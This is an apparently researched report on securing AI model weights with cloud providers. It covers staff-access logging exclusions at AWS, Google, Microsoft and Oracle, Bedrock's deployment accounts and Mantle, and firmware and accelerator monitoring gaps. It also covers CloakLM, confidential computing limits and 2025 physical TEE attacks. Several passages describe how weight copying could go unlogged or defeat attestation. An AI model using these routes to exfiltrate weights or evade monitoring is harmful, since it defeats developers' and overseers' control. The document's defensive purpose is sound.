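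Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases in which staff or automated access produces no log entry. One is a legal ban on telling the customer, so if a court or agency orders Google to hand over data and forbids disclosure, the developer's log won't show that access.

Another exclusion covers Google employees to whom the customer has given permissions in its own account, for instance to solve a support problem. Google records their activity in the ordinary audit logs, if the customer has switched those on. Those logs leave out reads of stored files by default, so a developer could invite an engineer to look at its systems and have no record of which files the engineer opened.

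Google also excludes its standard automated systems from Access Transparency. It says that several people have reviewed the security and privacy of the code these systems run, and that it checks that each job comes from reviewed code. The exclusion is sensible because it spares customers a flood of entries about routine copying and repairs. But an automated job could also copy a weight file without creating an entry, so the developer depends on Google's reviewers to catch harmful code.

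The records also exclude lookups of names, including those of storage buckets and virtual machines, so an employee could see a bucket's name without the customer knowing. A developer that names buckets after unreleased models needlessly exposes those names to cloud staff.

Google's list has no exception for emergencies, so an engineer who reads customer content during an urgent repair should still leave a log entry. Coverage is weakest on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's managed service for building and running AI systems, where Google acknowledges that staff access to customers' data "isn't always logged".

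### Microsoft's and Oracle's approval systems

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure works like Access Approval. Most support work doesn't require customer data. When an engineer does need it, they ask for temporary access, and if Microsoft's own approvers agree, the request goes to a person the customer has chosen, who can approve or reject it. Unanswered requests expire after four days. Azure's activity log, which the customer can read, records the requests and decisions. The service covers virtual machines, including their disks, so it should also cover rented GPU servers, which are virtual machines with accelerators attached.

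Customers have to switch Lockbox on, and even then Microsoft doesn't ask for their approval in an emergency that falls outside its standard procedures, such as a major outage. It also exempts accidental exposure, for example when an engineer fixing a fault captures network traffic that includes customer data. Customers can't veto a legal demand either.

Oracle has a stricter but narrower system, Operator Access Control, designed for its specialised database hardware, Exadata, including machines that Oracle runs in customers' own buildings. The customer approves a period of access and the kinds of action allowed, receives a log of the commands that Oracle's staff enter, and can end the session. These controls would suit a developer with model weights to protect, but the large clusters that Oracle rents out for AI are a different product.

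| System | Machines covered | Documented exceptions or limits | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | All current rented servers, including Trainium and GPU servers | Unencrypted disks; storage services such as S3 not mentioned | AWS |
| Google Access Transparency | Rented servers, TPUs, storage | Legal bans on notice; access the customer granted; automated systems; resource names | Customer |
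| Google Access Approval | Rented servers, TPUs, storage | Some limits on Google's managed AI platform | Customer, which decides on requests |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Virtual machines and many other Azure services | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands | Customer, which decides on requests |
| Oracle Operator Access Control | Exadata database machines | Not a control for rented AI clusters | Customer, which decides on requests |

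### No way in, or notice of entry

"No mechanism exists" means that a provider's staff cannot get in. "You will be told when it is used" implies that they can, and promises the customer a record. If AWS's claim is true, it is much better for a developer with weights to guard, because staff could not copy them. Notice arrives only during or after the access, when a thief may already have copied the weights.

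A failure of AWS's promise would be harder for a developer to detect than misuse of an ordinary support tool at Google. If AWS's servers have a way in that its engineers overlooked, AWS probably doesn't log access through it. The developer has no log of staff access to check, so it would see no change. If a Google engineer misuses an ordinary support tool, the developer should receive an entry with a reason that it can compare with its own support requests. An entry citing a support case that the developer never opened would be grounds for an investigation.

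A customer can also test part of Google's promise by putting a harmless file in a storage bucket, opening a support case that requires staff to look at it, and checking whether an entry appears in the log. A missing entry would reveal a problem, though finding one doesn't prove that the log is complete. Customers can't run an equivalent test to confirm that AWS's hosts have no login. AWS offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a customer's virtual machine started with the expected software, but the check relies on Nitro, so it can't independently verify the host beneath.

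An empty Access Transparency log may mean that no employee touched the weights, or that access went unlogged because of an exclusion on Google's list. AWS's claim is stronger in one respect, because AWS can't comply with a legal order by using a command that doesn't exist. It would first have to change the software, which would involve its developers and leave traces in its internal review process, but not in any record the customer can read.

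Requiring customer approval can prevent cloud staff from gaining access, but only if the developer has someone awake who understands the request, and if refusing it won't leave a service down. Even then, an engineer with a plausible reason might well get approval. Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox govern the official access route, and neither proves that no other route exists.

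A provider could make both promises at once. AWS already logs every administrative command sent to its hosts, and the design NCC described has no obvious obstacle to giving each customer the entries for its own machines. A developer that noticed strange traffic could then check whether AWS had been doing maintenance on that host at the time, instead of having to ask AWS as it would now. AWS makes a similar claim of zero operator access for Mantle, the engine that runs models in Bedrock, and the same reservation about visibility applies.

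AWS's promise also covers only AWS employees. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* tells customers they must take separate steps to keep their own administrators out of a virtual machine. There is a further dispute over whether a cloud company's employees count as "insiders" in a developer's security commitments.

### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore employed Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", to enter commands for the engineers, who explained what needed doing.

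ProPublica found that escorts often had much less technical expertise than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience. One told reporters that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but couldn't really tell if they did. An escort in that position can stop an engineer who asks for something obviously wrong, but would probably miss a harmful command that looks like ordinary maintenance.

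Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, and that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said that escorts were trained to protect sensitive data and that an internal review checked whether requests were safe. Days after the story appeared, the company announced that engineering teams based in China would no longer provide technical help for the Defense Department's cloud. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, also ordered a review.

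The engineers had "no direct access" in the sense that they didn't type the commands themselves. But if the escort can't understand the commands, the engineer effectively controls the system. ProPublica described the arrangement as a security risk but didn't report that anyone had used it to steal data. The arrangement concerned government systems, and the department's citizenship rule doesn't govern the commercial cloud where AI developers normally rent their servers.

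Escorting can also make a log misleading. The entry for an escorted session would presumably identify the escort, who held the account and entered the commands, but not the engineer who wrote them. To find out who wrote a command, an investigator would also need the support ticket and the messages between the two, and Microsoft would hold both.

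## Model services run by the cloud provider

A developer that rents servers can't see what the provider's staff do beneath its virtual machines, but it keeps its own logs of what happens inside them. A developer that hands its weights to a provider to run doesn't have those logs either. The provider administers the storage, the servers and usually the encryption keys, and sells access to the model to its own customers. The main example is Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

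A developer that rents servers is the cloud company's customer, so the logs and promises that the company offers its customers apply to it. On Bedrock, the customers are the businesses and programmers who send prompts (questions or instructions) to the models, and the developer is a supplier. A promise that AWS makes to Bedrock's customers therefore doesn't necessarily cover the developer's weights.

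### The deployment accounts

According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "model deployment account" for each developer in each region where the service runs. An account is AWS's basic unit of ownership, with its own resources, permissions and logs. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers have no access to them. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in these accounts. AWS mentions only software, but the copy must include the weights, because Bedrock couldn't run the model without them.

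This matches Anthropic's statement that its staff can't get in. Poolside, which makes AI models for writing software, also says its models are stored encrypted in a Bedrock deployment account that it can't access.

Separate accounts in each region mean more copies of the weights. Anthropic's guide lists 27 AWS regions from which customers can call Claude. In seven of them, customers can have requests processed within the region, so AWS must keep the weights of at least one Claude model there. The other 20 can pass requests to other regions, so AWS may or may not keep weights there.

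The separation protects the weights from some thieves. Someone who stole an Anthropic administrator's credentials might reach the copies on servers that Anthropic runs, but those credentials wouldn't give access to AWS's deployment accounts. The same barrier would stop a dishonest Anthropic employee, but it would also block Anthropic's security team if it tried to investigate a theft from Bedrock.

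### From delivery to use

Suppose a developer delivers a two-terabyte model to Bedrock. The weights start in the developer's own storage, where every read is logged if the developer has turned on data event logging. The delivery appears in that log as a very large authorised read, which the developer can check against its release schedule. A second read of the same size at a time the schedule doesn't explain would be a warning sign.

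The developer has no record of what happens to the model after AWS receives the file. AWS copies the model into its deployment accounts, moving terabytes between accounts that it owns. If an employee or intruder sent another copy to an account outside Bedrock, only AWS would have a log of it. The log entries would look much like those for the legitimate copies, so whoever monitors the log would need a list of the accounts that should receive the model.

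In a deployment account, the weights sit in storage until a server loads them. A service that adds servers when demand rises loads weights often, and each load should leave entries in AWS's storage and key logs. A thief who reread the file under a legitimate server's identity would be as hard to spot as on a developer's own servers, and only AWS could look for the theft.

Once the weights are in the accelerators' memory, neither the storage log nor the key log shows reads of them, so security depends on keeping unauthorised people and programs off the server.

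| Stage | Whose logs could show a copy | Can the developer read them? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own storage | Developer's | Yes |
| Delivery to AWS | Developer's for the sending, AWS's for the receipt | Its own part |
| Copying into the deployment accounts | AWS's | No |
| Storage in the deployment accounts | AWS's | No, unless the developer owns the encryption key |
| Loading onto a server | AWS's | No, unless the developer owns the encryption key |
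| In memory during use | Perhaps nobody's | No |
| Deletion after the model's withdrawal | AWS's | No |

AWS doesn't publish which logs it turns on in the deployment accounts, so the middle column lists only the companies that could hold a record. AWS says it logs, monitors and audits all staff access to systems that store or process customer data. Its description of the deployment accounts covers how models enter them but not how or when AWS deletes the models.

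Bedrock's customers have logs too, but these cover only their own calls to the model, so they wouldn't show anyone copying the weights from AWS's accounts.

### What Mantle protects

AWS's main defence against theft by its own staff is to give them no way into the systems that run the models. In December 2025, Anthony Liguori described how this works in Mantle, the engine that now runs models in Bedrock, in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. Liguori is Mantle's lead engineer. Under AWS's usual rules, employees can get temporary access to the systems they need for a particular task, but Mantle follows the Nitro approach instead. Liguori says that AWS hasn't installed the usual remote-login tools anywhere in Mantle, and that staff administer it through automation and restricted commands. AWS must also sign and verify every update to the inference software before deploying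 it.

AWS adds attestation to the parts of Mantle that handle model weights. When a server starts, a security component called the NitroTPM computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that the server loads. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. The NitroTPM signs the fingerprint, and another system can compare it with the value for approved software. If someone changed the serving program so that it also wrote the weights to a second location, the fingerprint would no longer match, even if the program still answered prompts normally.

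The protection depends on what happens after a mismatch, which AWS doesn't specify in its description of Mantle. Wilson writes that in Nitro Enclaves, a related AWS product for isolated computing, software must prove its identity before it receives sensitive material. If Mantle protects the key to the weights this way, a server running altered software could not decrypt them. If Mantle only records the mismatch, AWS would have to notice the record and stop the server before the copying finished. AWS also doesn't say whether anyone outside the company can check the measurements.

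AWS promises zero operator access to "customer data", giving prompts and completions (the model's answers) as examples. The weights aren't customer data in that sense. They should still be protected while they are on Mantle's servers, because employees can't log in to those servers to copy them. But Liguori doesn't describe the storage that holds the weights between uses, or the process that copies them into the deployment accounts. Stealing the weights at either point wouldn't require logging in to a Mantle server.

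Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026) that Mantle has "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but she gave no details that would let an outsider compare it with other services. NCC Group finished its review of Nitro's design more than two years before Liguori described Mantle, so the review can't be used to confirm Mantle's security.

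Bedrock has two endpoints, or web addresses to which customers send requests. Both use the Mantle engine, and every Bedrock model gets the zero-operator-access design, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. Only one endpoint is named after Mantle, which can confuse people about which models Mantle protects. Anthropic says its newest models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are available only through the other endpoint.

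### Records for the developer

In its public description of the deployment accounts, AWS doesn't promise developers a log of who accessed their weights, an alert about suspicious access, or a right to audit. Neither Liguori's description of Mantle nor Anthropic's guide to Claude on Bedrock includes such a promise. Developers may still have some of these protections, because their contracts with Amazon are private and could require it to report incidents or admit the developers' auditors.

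Anthropic requires audit logging where partners run its models, which gives some reason to expect such terms. But a requirement that AWS keep a log doesn't necessarily entitle Anthropic to read it. Anthropic could also have accepted periodic assurances from AWS that its staff had reviewed the log and found nothing.

AWS says the barrier is there to protect customers. Developers can't enter the deployment accounts, so they can't read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions. Many businesses want this; a bank, for example, may not want Anthropic or OpenAI to see what it asks. But the barrier also keeps developers from watching their own weights in those accounts.

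AWS could send developers the log entries for reads of their weight files without revealing customers' prompts, because those entries contain nothing that a customer typed. Developers would still have to trust AWS to send every entry.

Encryption keys offer another way, because the owner of a key gets a log entry when another account successfully uses the key. If the developer encrypted its weights with its own key and let Bedrock use it, the developer would receive entries when Bedrock decrypted the weights. It could compare these entries with the number of servers that AWS said it had started. Bucket keys would reduce the number of entries, as they do in a developer's own storage, so both companies would have to leave them off.

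Poolside's documentation shows that something close to this has existed. For an older way of deploying its models, Poolside says that the models in the Bedrock account are encrypted with "customer-managed" keys, which an AWS customer creates and controls. From the context, that customer seems to be the business using the model. The business would then receive the log entries for decryption, while Poolside, which has more to lose from a theft, would not.

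If the developer owned the key, it could stop the model for every Bedrock customer by withdrawing permission, deliberately or by accident. AWS might reasonably refuse developer ownership for that reason. Sending log entries would not create that risk.

Poolside also says that the host storing its model can't initiate outbound connections. A thief on such a machine couldn't send the file directly to an outside address, and would have to hide the weights in the model's answers or find a route beneath the virtual machine. This limit applied to Poolside's older deployments, and AWS makes no equivalent public statement about the hosts that run Claude or OpenAI's models.

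### The data-sharing rule for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 AWS announced an exception to the barrier between customers and developers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and AWS offered both on Bedrock the same day, but only to customers who agreed to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic required that the data be kept for 30 days and that people be able to review it. AWS told customers that their data would leave its "data and security boundary" once they agreed. For earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.8, the data had stayed inside that boundary.

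AWS attributed the rule to Anthropic and said that keeping the data for a limited time would let Anthropic find patterns of misuse that aren't visible in a single exchange. Such patterns are difficult for a developer to find when its model runs on a service it can't see into. Someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions can be hard to catch without the history.

AWS described the change less consistently. AWS (2026) gave customers access to Fable 5 on Bedrock and told them in a separate product notice that the service "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". A customer who read only that notice wouldn't have learned about the sharing.

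Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up the neutral position between customers and developers that led many companies to choose Bedrock. He accepted that customers should be responsible for their own settings, but objected that AWS gave security teams no warning and published instructions for turning sharing on before it published the rule that would block it across an organisation. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command.

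Farris also found that the command to change the setting for a whole account could go through the Mantle endpoint, whose events CloudTrail files under a different source name from the rest of Bedrock's. A monitoring rule that covered only Bedrock's usual source names would miss it, and AWS's list of the Mantle events recorded by CloudTrail didn't include that command. A customer could therefore have started sharing its prompts with Anthropic without its security team getting an alert.

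It is unclear whether Anthropic ever held copies of the data. Farris noted that an Anthropic support article described the retained Bedrock data as staying in the customer's AWS environment. He suggested that both companies could be right if the data remained in AWS's storage while Anthropic's software and reviewers read it there.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export-control directive. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, reports this but not what happened to the weights. AWS could have left the files in its deployment accounts, ready for the models' return, or deleted them. AWS later offered Fable 5 again.

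AWS has since stopped the sharing. When it announced Claude Fable 5.1, AWS said that customers didn't have to share data with the developer to use the model, and that Amazon's own staff would do the human review. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows one account that had been on the sharing setting since 9 June moving to the new one on 1 September. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the old setting is now "legacy" and no longer causes any sharing. AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them itself.

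The new rule limits AWS's promise to customers. Liguori had said that no operator from AWS, the customer or the developer could access customer data in Mantle. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now makes an exception for abuse checks, which allow AWS staff to read traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1 that automatic filters have flagged. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically.

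None of these arrangements gives a developer information about its weights. The June rule covered prompts and outputs, which AWS now keeps to itself. But the rule shows that AWS was willing to change Bedrock when Anthropic made a record a condition of supplying a model. Anthropic could also require a record of access to its weights, and may already have done so privately.

The prompts and outputs could have helped detect weight theft that hides the weights in a model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues' check for this reruns a sample of logged questions on a trusted copy of the model. A developer that received Bedrock's questions and answers, along with the random seeds, could have run the check without relying on AWS, though AWS doesn't mention sharing seeds. Now only AWS could run the check. For models such as Opus 4.8, whose prompts AWS doesn't store, it would have to do so before discarding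 each exchange.

AWS and Anthropic are also building controls over the retained prompts for some customers. Their programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the end of 2026. After that, the companies plan to let these customers keep the retained prompts and outputs in their own AWS accounts, under their own encryption keys and audit logs. Developers would benefit from the same controls over their weights, but neither company has announced any.

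### Microsoft and Google

Claude on Microsoft's Foundry differs from Claude on Bedrock because Anthropic operates both the version hosted on Azure and the one it hosts itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In the Azure version, Microsoft's infrastructure handles incoming requests and GPU computing (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), while Anthropic remains the seller and operator.

Anthropic should therefore be able to run its own monitoring agents on the machines that serve Claude on Azure, limit the machines' outgoing traffic, and keep the logs. Anthropic would still be unable to monitor Microsoft's staff and host software. The weights are in much the same position as on any server that Anthropic rents.

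Customers lose some privacy under this arrangement. InfoQ (2026) reports that even in the Azure version, automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, so some customer data can leave Azure. It also reports that Claude in Foundry had no European data zone, and quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

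Foundry also sells models from other developers in a way that resembles Bedrock. When customers rent a model through what Microsoft calls serverless deployment, Microsoft hosts and manages the model and processes the prompts itself. A developer can't tell from the Foundry name alone whether Microsoft or the developer will hold the server logs.

Google's equivalent is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud offers Claude in a Google-managed version, which processes data inside Google's boundary, and an Anthropic-managed version, which gives customers Anthropic's own platform with Google's logins and billing. In the Google-managed version, Google decides how to handle the data, and customers can log their own prompts and completions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. On the Gemini platform, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses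 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, and customers must agree to share them with Anthropic. AWS has ended this sharing rule for Fable 5, but Google hasn't.

| Service | Who runs the model | Who probably holds the logs of weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Anthropic for its own systems, Microsoft for the host |
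| Claude in Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and any company whose servers it rents |
| Other developers' models in Foundry, serverless | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic, and any company whose servers it rents |

The last column is inferred from who operates each service, because none of the companies publishes how it logs access to weights. The Google-managed version is the hardest to assess. Google acknowledges that it doesn't always log staff access to customers' data on the Gemini platform, and its Access Transparency entries go to the customer whose content an employee opened. If Google keeps Claude's weights in its own accounts, as AWS does, Anthropic wouldn't receive an entry when a Google employee opened them unless its contract with Google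 required one.

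## Hardware, firmware and networks beneath the virtual machine

Whichever company operates a model, its weights are loaded onto a physical server with accelerators. The developer's virtual machine, or the provider's serving software, controls only part of that server. Beneath this layer are several smaller computers with their own software, the links that carry the weights between chips, and the accelerators' memory.

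### Small computers inside the server

Administrators reach a server's management controller over a separate network. The controller works independently of the server's operating system, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The controller can change startup settings and install firmware, the built-in software that runs a piece of hardware. An intruder who controlled it could alter the server before the developer's virtual machine started.

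Network cards, storage controllers and accelerators have their own firmware. Altered firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so a developer can't clean a server by wiping it. The developer's monitoring agent starts after the firmware and runs above it, so it would probably not detect the change.

Some developers rent "bare metal", a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor. This gives them more control over the machine, as it did the previous customer. Guo and Tomlinson note that full access to a bare-metal server makes attacks on its startup firmware feasible. The usual defence is a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks each piece of firmware before the server runs it. That can stop a tampered server from starting, but the next customer learns of the tampering only if the provider tells them.

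These devices are also hard to examine after a break-in. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, quotes the incident-response firm Mandiant as saying it needed new methods to collect and analyse evidence in an investigation of proprietary network devices.

### The route to accelerator memory

When a service starts, the server reads the weights over the network into its main memory. It then sends them across PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its accelerators, into the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. A large model needs many accelerators. A two-terabyte model, for example, would need at least 25 of the Nvidia H100s that researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tested, which have 80 gigabytes of this memory each. Accelerators in the same server or rack exchange results over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and a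 network such as InfiniBand connects the racks. Engineers call these connections a fabric.

The weights cross PCIe in bulk only once, during loading. Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 gigabytes per second during loading, on a link that can carry 32, and much less traffic afterwards. A second transfer of that size in the middle of the day would therefore look odd to anyone measuring the traffic.

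Copying from accelerator memory is harder to spot, because the chip reads the weights every time it produces a token. Even if the hardware could log those reads, almost all the entries would be legitimate.

| Part | What it can record | Who gets the record |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Temperature, power draw and fan speed; perhaps administrators' commands | Provider |
| Network and storage cards | Traffic that passes through them | Provider; the customer gets flow logs if it has created them |
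| PCIe link | Amount of traffic | Whoever administers the software using the accelerator, if its monitoring collects this |
| Links between accelerators | Amount of traffic and errors | Mostly the provider |
| Accelerator memory | Nothing about individual reads | Nobody |
| Accelerator firmware | Signed report on its version and state, if confidential computing is on | The customer that requests it |

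The table is partly inferred because cloud companies don't publish a full list of what they collect from their hardware. The first three rows can provide clues to a theft, but none would show which file was copied. Guo and Tomlinson write that the hardware, firmware and drivers around accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring.

### Why standards miss the accelerator network

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compares widely used security standards with the way AI training sites work. The standards include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, its control catalogues SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, its AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. The think tank found that these standards work well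 in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training.

An ordinary data centre concentrates its defences where traffic enters and leaves. Inside, it divides the network into segments with firewalls between them, where security staff can inspect traffic. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, moving between accelerators in enormous volumes. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the usual points for inspecting traffic and enforcing rules "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics".

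Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that use remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the operating system at either end. Monitoring software that relies on the operating system therefore cannot inspect these transfers. The network fabric also has to make thousands of accelerators behave like one machine, and a firewall that examined every message would slow them all down.

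According to the same analysis, one break-in could spread across a whole cluster through the management network. The analysis recommends that operators give this network their highest level of protection, isolate it and monitor it where they can. It also warns that stopping a cluster to investigate a suspected theft wastes computing time. An operator might therefore keep a training run going when evidence of an intruder is weak.

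Checkpoints are another gap. Engineers save these copies of a model during training so that a run can resume after a failure, but the copies are also portable. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and to agree on terms for AI incidents such as weight theft, which existing standards lack.

The survey compares documents and doesn't inspect any data centre. It shows that the standards don't require these controls, but a careful operator might have built its own. It also assumes a site with one owner and one tenant, used only for training. When a cloud serves finished models to the public, other customers share the infrastructure and the provider's interests differ from the developer's, so the gaps there are probably wider.

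Guo and Tomlinson's draft does cover models in service and shared sites. It describes a "trust dilemma" in which the model's owner, its users and the data centre's operator each need protection from the others. NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Like the think tank, it finds that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own.

### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, which they described in June 2026, for a developer that trusts its own serving software but not the hardware around it. They consider attackers who could reach the weights without breaking into that software, whether from another customer's virtual machine or another server on the same infrastructure, from another customer's accelerator on the same fabric, or through physical access to the server. Earlier researchers had demonstrated thefts from outside the serving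 software, and Jain and colleagues say that one of these, which relied only on passively observing the hardware, left no trace in system logs.

In all three positions, the thief gets raw data without the index that shows which piece belongs where. This is normally a small obstacle, because common serving software stores the weights in long unbroken runs, in the order the model uses them. CloakLM breaks up this order. It loads the model's layers in a random sequence, scatters two-megabyte blocks of weights around the accelerator's memory, and fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with dummy traffic. The serving software keeps the index, so the model runs as before.

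The tests used three openly available models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. CloakLM cut the share of weights in unbroken runs from more than 90 percent to less than 3 percent. From a copy of an unprotected accelerator's memory, Jain and colleagues could rebuild a model of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With CloakLM on, they couldn't rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

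CloakLM did not measurably delay the models' answers. Rearranging the memory took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and performance held steady when this happened once every 1,500 steps. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds longer for the one with 30 billion. The paper gives this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but the figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights better. On that basis, a trillion-weight model would take roughly 19 minutes longer to load, or less if its accelerators loaded in parallel.

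These results are less reassuring for a frontier model. The researchers stopped at eight hours, but a thief with a complete copy of the memory could spend months on the problem or look for a better method. Eight minutes is also short, and a thief who could read every accelerator at once would need about the same time for the whole model. The test of an observer on the PCIe link used simulated traffic, and its target was a small image-type network that sorts inputs into two classes, not a language model.

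Jain and colleagues describe the aim of CloakLM as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because such an attacker could find the index. The provider controls those layers on a rented virtual machine, so CloakLM offers little protection against a dishonest engineer with control of the host. They also exclude training and data left in memory after a job ends.

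CloakLM makes stolen data harder to use but gives the developer no sign of a theft. Its dummy traffic may even hide one by keeping the PCIe links always busy. Without that traffic, a developer that measured the links could notice an unexplained burst.

### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights even from someone who controls the host. It needs support from both the main processor and the accelerator. Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's hypervisor and administrators should be able to read only encrypted data.

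Nvidia extended confidential computing to its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In confidential mode, the accelerator blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory, and data crosses the PCIe link encrypted. The accelerator also wipes memory before outsiders can reach it again. Guo and Tomlinson warn that without proper clearing, the next tenant on shared hardware might read data left by the previous one.

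*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM and Ohio State, tested what the host can still read from Nvidia's H100 GPU in confidential mode. The researchers scanned about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. In normal mode, nearly 8 percent returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 percent. Nvidia doesn't document what most of these registers do, so the researchers couldn't rule out a risk.

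Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the accelerator. Some exposed the type or timing of commands, though the contents stayed encrypted. The route that normally carries model weights runs through Nvidia's closed software. They expected it to use encryption and saw encryption keys in use, but couldn't follow the data all the way, so they marked the route's security as unknown. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

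Before sending anything secret, the developer can ask the accelerator for an attestation report. The report contains 64 measurements of the accelerator's firmware and configuration, signed with a key derived from a secret Nvidia builds into each chip. Software in the virtual machine compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. This gives the developer direct evidence, which it would otherwise lack, about the firmware on a machine it doesn't own. Trusting this evidence means trusting Nvidia, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values.

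Attestation reports the state of a machine but doesn't record attempts to read its memory. A host program that tries to read a hidden register usually gets zeros, which protects the contents but doesn't alert the developer to the attempt.

### Where the protection stops

Confidential computing controls who can read an H100's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip needs the weights too often and too fast for encryption to be practical. Someone who got past the access controls, or probed the memory physically, would find readable weights. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security assumptions exclude probing memory inside the chip package, which is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

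Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does, and that it also encrypts the links between accelerators. Jain and colleagues say that memory stays unencrypted on both generations, but the study they cite for this tested only the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* didn't test Blackwell either, because no cloud provider then offered the chips in confidential mode. A developer should check with Nvidia before relying on either claim.

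Another limit is that NVLink traffic between H100 accelerators isn't encrypted in hardware. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode for several H100s that encrypts only the link to the main processor. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left the links between accelerators unencrypted for performance reasons. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed two kinds of setup, single accelerators of either generation and groups of eight Hopper chips in Protected PCIe mode. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, less than a third of a two-terabyte model.

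In 2026 Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extended confidential computing to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same performance at that scale as without encryption. A rack is large enough for a two-terabyte model, which removes the most obvious obstacle for frontier developers. Jain and colleagues point out that traffic between racks is not covered, and that a single machine without confidential computing breaks the chain of protection. Developers would have to encrypt data themselves before it left the rack.

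The protection slows models down, which has discouraged adoption. Jain and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 10 to 20 percent and say that most models run without the protection. NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of normal performance on Blackwell, but this is the company's own best-case figure. Some chips lack the feature altogether, as Google's TPUs did when elsiejang1 wrote about them in a newsletter. elsiejang1 also argues there that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

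### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the main processor's half of the system, all using inexpensive equipment placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked against DDR4, an older type of server memory. TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed on 28 October, worked against the newer DDR5 and the latest Intel and AMD protections.

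Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an account that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, estimates about 15 minutes. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. A stranger would struggle to get both in a commercial data centre, but an insider at the cloud company might already have one of them.

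The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same location always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, someone could certify an unprotected machine as protected. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation depends on the confidential virtual machine.

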